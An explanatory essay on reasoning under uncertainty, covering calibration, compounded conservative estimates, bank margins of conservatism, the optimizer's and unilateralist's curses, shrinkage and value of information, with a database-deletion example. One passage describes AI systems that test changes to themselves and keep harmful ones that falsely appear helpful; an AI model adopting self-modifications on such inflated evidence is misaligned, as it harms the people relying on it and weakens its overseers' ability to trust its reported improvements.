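Weather forecasts show the effect on a large scale, because anyone can compare them with the weather. In 2008 Eric Bickel and Seong Dae Kim examined 14 months of the Weather Channel's rain forecasts for 42 places in the United States. Near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but lower ones overstated the chance of rain. According to the forecaster Nate Silver, when the channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. The usual explanation is that viewers resent unexpected rain more than unexpected sunshine.

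An inflated rain forecast does little harm to a viewer deciding whether to carry an umbrella. It matters more to a house painter who can cover the day's work for $10 and would lose $100 if rain spoiled it. Covering is worthwhile when the chance of rain is at least 10%. The painter sees a forecast of 20% and covers the work, but the real chance is 5%, so the expected damage is only $5. Over 100 such days, the painter spends $1,000 to avoid about $500 of damage. The painter can't correct every forecast by the same factor, because forecasts of 40% and above were about right.

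People may inflate a probability in this way without intending to. In 2009 Adam Harris, Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn showed participants a clear picture of how likely an event was and asked them to estimate its probability. Participants gave higher estimates when the event would be extremely bad than when it was more neutral, at least for events that someone could do something about. The researchers suggested that people lean towards overestimating a disaster because underestimating it usually does more harm. On this account, severity can raise the estimate people give without biasing their underlying belief.

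Listeners also tend to read a higher probability into a word like "unlikely" when the outcome is severe. If an adviser has already replaced "very unlikely" with "unlikely" out of caution, the listener may raise the probability again.

It is harder to tell whether the IPCC's language has caution of this kind. Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019) counted the terms for confidence and likelihood in the physical science part of the fifth assessment. They called the tone "remarkably conservative" because the average confidence was only "medium" and the average likelihood only "likely" or "unlikely". They attributed this to the panel's own guidance, the complexity of the research and exposure to political disputes. But a word count can't show that the IPCC understated anything, because "medium confidence" was the right description if the evidence for a typical finding was middling. Of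 the three causes, only exposure to political disputes would be a reason to suspect shading.

Readers don't interpret likelihood terms uniformly. *Confidence Levels and Likelihood Terms in IPCC Reports* reports a survey in which experts gave wider probability ranges for the same term when it came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence". Their ranges agreed only partly with the official ones. An adviser who shades a term therefore can't predict what probability the reader will infer.

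### Five cautious steps

Five moderately cautious steps, of the kind Nichols and Zeckhauser complained about, are enough to produce an absurd figure.

Suppose the cancer risk from a polluted well is the product of five independent factors, such as the concentration of the chemical, the amount of water people drink and the number of years they live nearby. Each factor is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and all five curves have the same standard deviation σ. The 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. If the assessor sets every factor at its 95th percentile, the logarithm of the product lies

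$$5 \times 1.645\,\sigma = 8.22\,\sigma$$

above its middle value. But independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is only √5 σ, or 2.24σ. The assessor's figure is therefore

$$\frac{8.22\,\sigma}{2.24\,\sigma} \approx 3.68$$

standard deviations above the middle. That is about the 99.99th percentile, with roughly one chance in 8,500 that the true product is higher. An assessor who wanted the 95th percentile of the *risk* should have set each factor at about its 77th.

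The error in the risk itself can be large. If the 95th percentile of each factor is three times its median, multiplying the five cautious values gives 3⁵, or 243, times the median risk. The true 95th percentile of the risk is only about 12 times the median, and the average is about 3 times the median. The final figure is therefore about 80 times the average, which none of the assessors chose, although each could defend a factor of three as reasonable prudence.

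### Adding the caution separately

One remedy is to report the best estimate and the caution as two separate numbers. *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting* (Hill, 2019) develops a formal version in which advisers report both what they believe and how confident they are in those beliefs. Hill argues that this keeps beliefs separate from values when someone uses the report to make a decision.

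European banks do something similar with loans. Many estimate the probability that each type of borrower will default, and the estimate helps determine how much capital the bank must hold against losses. If the estimate is too low, the bank may fail. EU law therefore requires banks to add a *margin of conservatism* to their estimates. The margin must reflect the likely size of the estimation errors and be larger when the data or methods are poor.

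In 2017 the European Banking Authority, an EU regulator, issued guidelines that describe how to add a margin to an estimate. A bank first corrects any known bias to get a best estimate. It then adds a margin for three kinds of remaining doubt: flaws in its data and methods, changes in factors such as lending standards or the market, and ordinary statistical error. The bank has to calculate and document these amounts separately, and it can't use a margin as an excuse to leave a flaw uncorrected.

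Suppose the best estimate is that 2% of a group of borrowers will default in a year, and the three margins are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points. The bank uses 2.5% to calculate its capital. It can still use 2% for its accounts, because international rules require an unbiased estimate of expected losses there. If an analyst had reported only 2.5% to be safe, the accounts would have been wrong, and a manager might have added another half a point.

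The margin reflects both evidence and stakes. Its size depends on how uncertain the estimate is, so better data should shrink it. But it always raises the estimate, because regulators worry more about a bank with too little capital than about one with too much. Keeping the margin separate also lets others check whether it is excessive. If the three errors in the example are independent and bell-shaped, and each margin covers its own error equally well, a joint margin of 0.3 points would cover the combined error just as well, whereas adding the three margins gives 0.5. A supervisor can notice this only by seeing all three margins, not just the final 2.5%.

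The database operator could copy the practice. With 97 successes in 100 changes, a true success rate as low as about 92% is still plausible. The operator can write "97%, or 92% allowing for the short log", so the approver sees both the best estimate and how much another hundred results might change it.

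## Which discounts does the evidence justify, whatever the stakes?

European regulators require a bank to correct any known bias in an estimate before it adds a margin for caution. Anyone about to act can expect several such biases. For example, people tend to act on high estimates and hold back on low ones, so the estimates they act on are more likely to be too high than estimates in general. The right correction doesn't depend on how much harm a failure would do, although high stakes often accompany the error and can make it larger.

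### Choosing the option that looks best

Suppose three options are each worth 0, and an analyst estimates each value. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so each estimate is right on average. The highest of the three estimates, however, averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option and expects to gain 0.85 will gain nothing.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their figures, in which the average overestimate is 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten. The overestimate is smaller when the estimates share their errors. If every plan for an oil field uses the same guess about how much oil is there, a bad guess raises or lowers all the estimates together.

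The curse can also arise when some options are better than others. The option the analyst picks has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, and a true value no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's. The best option's error averages zero, so the picked option's estimate can't be too low on average. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and still overestimates the picked option's value by 0.54 on average. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 for this case, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected it after a reader noticed an error in their simulation.

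*The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that the analyst isn't necessarily making a bad choice. If the estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest one is still the best choice. But the inflation matters when the analyst uses that estimate to decide whether to act at all. Suppose the database operator has three scripts for deleting tables, each of which works 90% of the time. The operator runs each script 20 times on test copies and picks the one with the best record. On average the winner succeeds in 95.3% of its tests, and about three times in four it succeeds in at least 19 of the 20, which appears to meet the required 95%. Yet running it on the live database is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 19 = −1 unit on average.

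A single option can have the same problem if the agent acts only when the option looks good. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers AI systems that test proposed changes to themselves and keep the ones that seem to help. Suppose a change does 1 unit of harm and the test has a standard error of 1. The change passes only when the error in its favour is larger than 1, which happens 16% of the time. In those cases the test overstates the effect by 1.53 units on average, so the change appears to do about 0.53 units of good.

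### Shrinking the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes, is to combine each estimate with what the analyst would have expected before making it. If the true values and the errors both follow bell curves, the corrected estimate is

$$m + w\,(\text{estimate} - m), \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{error}}^2}$$

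Here m is the average true value of options of this kind, σ_true measures how much their true values vary, and σ_error measures how noisy the estimates are. Statisticians call this adjustment *shrinkage*, because it moves each estimate part of the way towards the average.

In the first example the true values don't vary, so w is 0 and the winner's 0.85 correctly shrinks to 0. Now suppose the true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the same as the errors. The option that looks best of the three then has an estimated value of 1.20 on average. The weight w is one half, so the corrected estimate is 0.60, which matches the winner's average true value.

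Shrinkage can also change which option ranks first. Suppose a well-tested option has an estimated value of 2 with an error of 0.5, and a speculative one has an estimated value of 3 with an error of 2. If true values again vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the weights on the two estimates are 0.8 and 0.2. The corrected estimates are then 1.6 and 0.6, so the well-tested option is better.

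Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, note that the overestimate among accepted options grows as the bar for accepting them rises, because an option needs more luck to clear a higher bar. If high stakes lead an operator to raise the required confidence from 95% to 98%, the uncorrected estimates that pass will therefore be more inflated. Mudd and colleagues also prove that a shrunken estimate needs no further adjustment for selection, however high the bar, if the assumed spread of true values is right. The exception is when someone tests one change many times and keeps only the tests it passed.

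The assumed spread may be wrong. Mudd and colleagues tested their method on 167 experiments that Meta had run twice, using the second run to judge estimates from the first. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error by 12%, but it shrank some real successes too much. A version that shrinks extreme results less reduced the error by 21%.

An operator who doesn't know the spread can run the winning script another 20 times. The success rate in those runs is unbiased because they played no part in the choice. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) simulated a related method that uses separate parts of the data to pick the winner and to estimate its value. This method removed bias best when the options were similar. When they differed widely, the uncorrected estimate did best because luck rarely decided the winner.

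### When the argument itself is wrong

Suppose a report calculates that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

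If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance of happening in that case, then

$$P(X) = 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 0.001 \times 0.001 \approx 10^{-6}$$

The risk is about one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

The chance of a flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospitals get a drug dose wrong 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction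 involving lithium-7.

The paper's main example is the safety of particle colliders. One safety analysis put the risk that a collider at Brookhaven in New York would turn the Earth into "strange matter" below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error at each step gives a 0.3% chance that the argument fails. The argument did have a flaw, because it relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, and people could only observe a planet that had survived. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this, and their corrected limit was lower, one in a trillion per year. So finding a flaw doesn't always mean that the danger is greater than the argument implied.

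*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of an even smaller probability, below 10⁻⁴⁰, that the Large Hadron Collider would create a dangerous black hole. We learn almost nothing about the real risk from a number that small, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is much larger.

The same formula applies to the operator. Suppose the operator calculates a 99.99% chance of success because no program has read the tables for a year. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance that this reasoning is faulty, perhaps because the access log misses some programs, and that the deletion would then have a 50% chance of working. The corrected confidence is 0.98 × 0.9999 + 0.02 × 0.5, or about 99.0%. If failure would lose 19 units, the operator should still go ahead. If it would lose 999, the required confidence is 99.9%, and the deletion is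 worth about −9 units instead of the +0.9 from the first calculation.

The argument is equally likely to be flawed whatever the stakes. But the required confidence is close to 100% only when failure would be very harmful, and at that level even a small chance of a flaw in the argument can change the decision. A one in a thousand chance of a flaw would barely change a confidence of 97%.

The risk if the argument fails is the hardest number to estimate. Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They say that a pencil has no plausible way of doing so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two possibilities cancel out. Colliders and deletions are different because people can describe how they might do harm.

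A second, independent argument can reduce the risk added by a possible failure of the first. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. In the example, the possibility of failure then adds one in a billion to the risk instead of one in a million. This works only if the arguments are independent, which they aren't if both use the same access log.

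### Rare and unfamiliar actions

People rarely attempt very dangerous actions, so they have few results to learn from. An agent's model may be accurate for ordinary cases but poor for the unusual one it faces. Searching for the best option makes such errors more likely. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate and calibrated on past data but recommends a treatment with little data behind it, predicting a large benefit when the treatment has none.

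A common safeguard is to take the *outside view*, an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People planning a project usually take an inside view, imagining the steps and how each will go. The outside view starts from how often similar projects succeeded, then adjusts for what is special about this one. *AlphaBet* (2026) instructs AI agents that forecast events to take the outside view, so that a vivid but unusual story doesn't dominate the forecast.

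Suppose a rehearsal on a test copy goes smoothly for 95% of the deletions that would work and 40% of those that would fail. A smooth rehearsal then multiplies the odds of success by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. This raises the operator's confidence to 97% on a familiar type of database where 93% of deletions work, but only to about 90% on an unfamiliar type where 80% work. An operator who writes 97% for both has ignored the base rate, and going ahead with the deletion on the unfamiliar type has an expected value of about −0.9 units.

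Forecasters sometimes have good reasons to depart from the base rate. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) compared experts' sales forecasts with the growth of similar firms. The two roughly agreed for the manufacturer 3M. For Amazon, 43 experts forecast growth of 14% to 23%, which was optimistic compared with 1,073 similar firms. The experts may have been right, because Amazon had a history of fast growth, but forecasts that optimistic need specific reasons.

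It is also unclear which past cases count as similar. The operator could use all 200 changes in the log, only those to live databases, or only deletions on this type of database. A narrow group resembles the new case more closely but contains fewer results. Shrinkage is a compromise that combines the narrow group's results with the success rate of a wider group. Suppose the log contains only four deletions on this type of database, all of which worked, and 90% of live-database changes worked. If the operator gives the wider group the weight of 20 changes, the estimate is (18 + 4)/(20 + 4), or about 92%.

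This error tends to occur when stakes are high because people rarely attempt dangerous actions, which leaves few past cases to judge from. High stakes can also make the recorded success rate too high or too low. If a team has attempted only the changes that looked safest, its success rate will be too high for a change it would once have refused. But people also take more care with live databases, and where that care works, the base rate for those changes should be higher than the record suggests.

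### When any one of several people can act

In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner, thought a few would do little harm and imported a dozen or two. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue that such mistakes are predictable even if everyone means well, because the most optimistic person decides when any one person can act for the group.

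Suppose an action would do 1 unit of harm, and each person estimates its value with an independent error whose standard deviation is 1. One person will wrongly judge the action worthwhile 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50% with four people and 58% with five.

The remedy is for each person to ask what the action would be worth if everyone else had decided against it, because only then does their decision change the outcome. In one version of the model, true values vary around zero as widely as the errors in people's estimates do. A person deciding alone should then act on any estimate above 0, but two people should each require at least 0.54, and four about 1.

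The operator may already have evidence of what the others think. Suppose three colleagues could also have deleted the table during the past year, but none did. If each colleague leaves alone 60% of the tables that are safe to delete and 80% of those that aren't, each one's inaction multiplies the odds of success by 0.75. An operator who was 97% confident from studying the table alone should therefore lower their confidence to about 93%, which is below the required 95%. This assumes that the colleagues judge independently. If all three followed the same advice, their inaction would be weaker evidence.

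This problem comes from the number of people who can act and the errors in their judgments, so it would arise even if the action were harmless. It is more serious when the action is irreversible, because nobody can undo the optimist's mistake.

Bostrom and colleagues also describe solutions that don't require anyone to change their beliefs. The group could vote, or let its tallest member decide. Choosing by height removes the bias because tall people aren't especially optimistic. Their slogan for this approach is "comply in action, defy in thought". An operator who follows it can keep reporting an honest confidence while leaving the decision to the group.

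The main objection, made in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, is that unilateral action has often done good. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access would probably have opposed the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some extra boldness helped. The second reply limits their own advice, because a further discount would make decisions worse in a team where people are already too afraid to act.

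### Corrections that raise the number

Shrinkage raises estimates that are below the average and lowers those above it. Suppose the operator's earlier scripts had success rates so close to 90% that this history counts for as much as 80 extra test runs. The operator then tests each new script 20 times.

| Successes in 20 tests | Raw success rate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 92% |
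| 19 | 95% | 91% |
| 18 | 90% | 90% |
| 14 | 70% | 86% |
| 10 | 50% | 82% |

The correction lowers the estimate for the script that never failed by 8 points and raises the estimate for the script that failed six times by 16. A discount based on stakes would never raise an estimate. If someone's corrections only ever lower confidence, even for scripts that did unusually badly, they are probably being cautious rather than correcting an error.

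The other corrections can also raise stated confidence. The formula for argument failure is a weighted average of the probability based on the argument and the probability one would give without it, so doubting an argument that a deletion will almost certainly fail should raise the estimated chance of success. If any one of four approvers can block a change, the most pessimistic one decides, so each approver should make the opposite adjustment and be slower to block it.

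An operator can also correct for the same error twice. In a log of changes the operator chose to make, the 97% success rate already reflects any lucky test results, faulty arguments and warnings from colleagues' inaction that affected those changes. If the next change is similar and the operator chooses it the same way, subtracting a few more points for each of these would make the estimate too low.

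### Does the discounting ever stop?

If the operator should doubt the first estimate, perhaps they should also doubt the corrected one, and every later correction. The philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that every judgment about our own reliability is itself uncertain, so each new doubt takes something away until there is "nothing of the original probability". An operator who started at 97% and multiplied by 97% for each new doubt would be below 5% after a hundred rounds.

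That multiplication leaves out the chance that the deletion works even though the operator's reasoning is wrong. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the reasoning is faulty, and that the deletion would then have a 50% chance of working. The operator's confidence falls from 97% to 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.5, or about 95.6%. Now suppose the operator also doubts the 3%, and thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The average is still 3%, so the confidence stays at 95.6%. A further doubt changes the estimate only if it gives a reason to think the previous figure was too high or too low. Even if the operator kept repeating the first correction without such a reason, the confidence would approach 50%, the deletion's chance of working if the reasoning is faulty, rather than zero.

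In *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, Millican notes that recent defenders of Hume reject the older reply that repeated doubt need not lower a probability. His own, more basic objection is that reason doesn't oblige anyone to keep repeating the assessment.

If the assumed average and spread are right, correcting for the optimizer's curse already allows for the analyst picking the highest corrected estimate, so no second discount is needed. In the earlier example, the winner's corrected estimate was 0.60, and its true value also averaged 0.60. If the assumptions are wrong, the analyst needs better evidence about how such options usually turn out, and that evidence may show that the first correction was too large.

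Ord and colleagues applied their argument to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take the report's risk estimate of one in a billion at face value. The remaining 10% chance that the risk is one in a million still gives an overall risk of about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

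## Does irreducible uncertainty call for a lower confidence?

Suppose the operator's remaining 3% doubt about a deletion comes entirely from the chance that the server loses power halfway through. No check would reveal whether that will happen, and nobody can reduce the risk, but a stated confidence of 97% already allows for it. If power cuts ruin 3 deletions in 100 and the other 97 succeed, an operator who lowers the figure further counts the power cuts twice.

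In a coin toss, the probability of heads is 50% because nobody can predict the outcome. Someone who lowers it to 45% because the toss is unpredictable also raises the probability of tails to 55%, with no reason to favour tails.

### What counts as irreducible?

Irreducible uncertainty is also called *aleatoric*. Machine-learning researchers usually distinguish it from *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data would remove. Several recent papers argue that this distinction is much less clear than it looks.

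Even the coin toss may not be irreducibly uncertain. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the toss better than chance. Similarly, a power cut that seems like pure chance to the operator may be predictable to an engineer who has seen the electricity company's maintenance schedule. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, proposed a practical definition for engineers, in which uncertainty is epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it.

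The formal definitions also conflict. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a learner who has narrowed the possible models to two, one in which an event always happens and one in which it never does. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum under a definition based on how much the possible models disagree, but close to zero under one based on how many models remain. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments in which standard estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999, so the estimates measured almost the same thing.

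Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that more data may never remove a doubt that comes purely from missing knowledge. To apply this to the operator, suppose a live database has a hidden setting that is equally likely to be on or off, and the deletion works only if it is on. Test copies behave the same either way, so after a million tests on them the operator's confidence is still 50%, but one look at the live database would reveal the setting. Young therefore distinguishes uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce from uncertainty that only a different kind of observation would reduce. Engineers often train several models and treat disagreement among them as a sign of missing knowledge. In this example, well-trained models would all answer 50%, so they would agree even though the doubt remained.

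In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) suggest starting from the decision instead. How much uncertainty an agent can remove depends on the consequences of its errors, how it learns and which data it can collect. For the operator, then, a doubt is irreducible if no check available before the deletion would reduce it.

### Telling chance from ignorance

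Calibration can't show whether a stated probability reflects irreducible uncertainty or the limits of the program that produced it. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that estimates a 50% chance that a patient needs a cast. The X-ray may be truly ambiguous, or a doctor may be able to interpret it when the program can't. If half of the patients given this estimate need casts, the program is calibrated in both cases.

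A second, independent opinion on each X-ray would show whether the X-rays are ambiguous or clear. Two doctors will disagree about half the time on ambiguous X-rays and always agree on clear ones.

The operator could do the same by running each of 1,000 changes twice, on two identical copies of the database. Suppose 3% of runs fail. If the failures are due to chance alone, about 58 changes will work once and fail once, and only about one will fail twice. If the failures come from faults in the changes themselves, 30 will fail twice and none will give mixed results. But the operator can't tell these cases apart from a log in which each change ran only once, and some actions, such as treating a patient, can't be repeated under identical conditions.

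### Two operators who both say 90%

An agent can also be unsure of the probability itself. Suppose a newcomer and a veteran both give a type of change a 90% chance of working. The newcomer bases this on nine successes in ten earlier changes, and the veteran on 900 successes in 1,000.

Statisticians describe such opinions with a *beta distribution*, which shows how plausible each possible success rate is. The newcomer's is Beta(9, 1) and the veteran's is Beta(900, 100). Both average 90%, but the newcomer thinks the true rate is probably between 72% and 99%, while the veteran thinks it is probably between 88% and 92%.

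For one change, this difference doesn't matter. The chance of success is the average of the possible rates, which is 90% for both operators, so the change has the same expected value. Now suppose each operator plans ten changes that all share the same unknown rate p. The chance that all ten work is the average of p¹⁰, which for the newcomer is

$$\mathbb{E}[p^{10}] = \int_0^1 p^{10}\cdot 9p^8\,dp = \frac{9}{19} \approx 0.47$$

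For the veteran it is about 0.35, almost the same as 0.9¹⁰.

| | Newcomer | Veteran |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one change works | 90% | 90% |
| Expected successes in ten | 9 | 9 |
| Chance that all ten work | 47% | 35% |
| Chance that four or more fail | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Confidence after one failure | 82% | 89.9% |
| Confidence after ten successes | 95% | 90.1% |

The newcomer is more likely to have no failures and also more likely to have many, because the same unknown failure rate applies to all ten changes. If the team can repair only three failures in a week, the newcomer's plan is about four times as likely to cause more than it can repair.

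Lowering the 90% wouldn't convey this. A reader who treats the ten changes as independent would need 93% to calculate the right chance of a perfect run, but about 85% to calculate the right chance of four or more failures. For a single change, the right figure is still 90%. The newcomer should report 90% and add that it is based on ten changes.

The newcomer can also learn more from going slowly. If a change needs 86% confidence, the newcomer should stop after one failure, while the veteran should carry on. Making all ten changes at once would remove the chance to stop.

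### When advisers give a range

In spring 2011, President Obama's advisers gave him probabilities ranging from 30% or 40% to 95% that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Obama concluded that the odds were about even. In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013) argue that when the choice is whether or not to act now, a range always implies a single probability. If a draw from one urn wins 40% of the time and a draw from another 80%, and you can't tell the urns apart, your chance of winning is 60%. Giving equal weight to estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% yields 69%, so Obama seems to have given the low estimates extra weight.

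Some theorists reject this averaging and reason from the whole set of plausible probabilities. But even on Friedman and Zeckhauser's view, the single number doesn't show how much the estimate might change if the president waited. They imagine three reports that all give a 70% chance today but differ in what analysts might believe a month later. To see what waiting is worth, suppose a successful raid gains 1 unit and a raid on the wrong house loses either 1 or 3.

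| What analysts might believe in a month | Value of waiting if a mistake loses 1 | Value of waiting if a mistake loses 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 70% or 80%, equally likely | 0 | 0.07 |
| 80% (three times in four), 50% (one in five) or 0% (one in twenty) | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 100% (35 times in 100), 70% (50 in 100) or 0% (15 in 100) | 0.15 | 0.35 |

In the top row, waiting is worth nothing if a mistake loses 1, because the raid then requires only 50% confidence and no likely news would change the decision. If a mistake loses 3, the raid requires 75% confidence, so the president shouldn't order it today but might in a month. The stakes change the value of waiting in every row, but they don't change today's probability of 70%.

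These values leave out the risk of delay, which mattered in Abbottabad because bin Laden might have noticed the surveillance and fled. In a later paper, *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2017), Friedman and Zeckhauser say that by spring 2011 officials had run out of practical ways to learn more. The evidence was still inconclusive, but waiting longer would have added little to it.

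### What a check is worth

The *value of information* is the expected result of deciding after a check, minus the expected result of deciding now. The operator's perfect test was worth 0.57 units when a failure would lose 19, but only if the cause of any failure already exists when the test is run. If power cuts cause all the failures, a test this afternoon can't show whether the power will fail tonight, so it is worth nothing.

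In practice, often only part of the uncertainty can be reduced. Suppose two percentage points of the 3% come from programs the operator may have overlooked, and one comes from power cuts. A search that finds every overlooked program is worth 0.02 × 19 = 0.38, so the operator should do it if it takes time worth 0.10.

An imperfect check is worth less than a perfect one. The earlier rehearsal, for example, goes smoothly for 95% of the deletions that would work and 40% of those that would fail. If the operator goes ahead only after a smooth rehearsal, the expected value is 0.97 × 0.95 − 0.03 × 0.40 × 19 = 0.69 units. That is 0.29 units more than going ahead without a rehearsal, so the rehearsal is worth about half as much as a perfect test.

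Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models use this calculation to decide whether to ask a user another question. A model asked only if the expected improvement exceeded the penalty for asking. In one experiment, the models played a guessing game in which they earned 1 point for correctly identifying an animal and 10 for a correct medical diagnosis. The method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across four kinds of task. The alternatives included asking until confidence reached a fixed level, which the researchers had to retune for each task and penalty.

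Lowering the stated confidence distorts this calculation. If the operator is 97% confident but reports 92% out of caution, deleting the tables without a test appears to have a negative value, and a perfect test appears to be worth 0.92 instead of 0.57. A team that believes the 92% figure would pay 0.70 for the test, although it would do better to delete the tables without one.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) studies the same choice for a model that can answer a question directly or look it up first. Suppose looking it up reduces the reward for a correct answer by 10% and makes the model 85% likely to be right. The expected reward for looking it up is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, so a model that is 80% sure should answer directly. If the model understated its confidence as 70%, it would look the answer up needlessly. Ding and colleagues therefore used past results to correct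 the model's stated confidence before giving it back to the model. On one set of trivia questions, this reduced the expected calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029.

### When no check can help

If the danger is a power cut, the operator can still make a failure less harmful. Suppose making a backup uses up 0.10 units of the deletion's value and reduces the loss from a failure to 4 units. The deletion is then worth 0.97 − 0.03 × 4 − 0.10 = 0.75 units instead of 0.40. The operator might also rename the tables for a month before deleting them, so that anyone who still needs them can get them back. These precautions also help when the danger is an overlooked program, but they matter most when the operator has nothing left to check.

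Splitting the action into smaller steps is a more limited remedy. Suppose the operator deletes ten tables on ten different nights instead of all at once, and each deletion carries a tenth of the gain and loss. The average total is still 0.40, but a single power cut now loses 1.9 units instead of 19. This is worth doing if the team couldn't survive a loss of 19. An operator who cares only about the average benefits only if they can learn something from the first night about the later ones. For example, if the danger is one program that reads all ten tables, the operator can lose 1.9 on the first night, stop, and avoid losing the other 17.1.

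### What should the operator report?

The change request should give the probability, what it rests on, and how far new evidence could move it.

| Source of doubt | Probability | Basis | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overlooked program | 97% | 100 similar changes | A search of the access log would raise it to almost 100% or lower it to almost 0% |
| A power cut | 97% | 100 similar changes | Nothing the operator can check today, though a backup would limit the loss |
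| An unfamiliar type of database | 90% | Ten similar changes | One failure would lower it to 82%, and ten successes would raise it to 95% |

Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that the last column can also be used to check the probability. Today's figure should equal the average of the figures the operator might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. For the overlooked program, a 97% chance of ending near 100% and a 3% chance of ending near 0% average out at 97%. If the operator expects the search to lower the figure on average, the present 97% is too high and should come down now, which would be an evidence-based discount.

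Kirchhof and colleagues similarly want language models to tell users which answers are possible, why the model is unsure and what would help. For example, someone who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out may need to say which country they mean. But Kirchhof and colleagues accept that a calibrated number is better when another program reads the output, because a program can easily compare a number with a threshold.

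The basis for an estimate can matter even when further evidence wouldn't change the decision. In 2007 American analysts were virtually certain that a building at al-Kibar in Syria was a military nuclear site, but they had little direct evidence of a weapons programme. President Bush decided not to bomb it. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that many people think it is wrong to do harm without concrete evidence, however likely the suspicion is. A leader who agrees needs to know how good the evidence is, and can't learn this from a probability that an analyst has lowered without saying so.

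Decision makers seem able to use these details. Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 national security officials short scenarios, such as a hostage rescue with a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were in the building. The scenarios also varied how reliable the evidence was, how much analysts disagreed and whether more investigation could change the estimate. Each of these three factors separately affected how the officials judged the proposed action.

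## Can a cautious agent reason from a pessimistic probability?

So far, the operator has chosen the action with the best average result. A risk-averse agent gives bad outcomes extra weight, which can be exactly equivalent to using a lower probability of success. This is the best theoretical argument for using a pessimistic probability.

### Averaging only the worst outcomes

A common measure for risk-averse agents is *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. It is the average result over the worst share α of outcomes, for example the worst 10%. The deletion fails 3% of the time, so its worst 10% consists of all the failures and 7 percentage points of successes:

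$$\frac{0.03\times(-19)+0.07\times 1}{0.10}=-5.0$$

An agent who judges by the worst tenth should leave the tables alone, although the average over all outcomes is 0.40.

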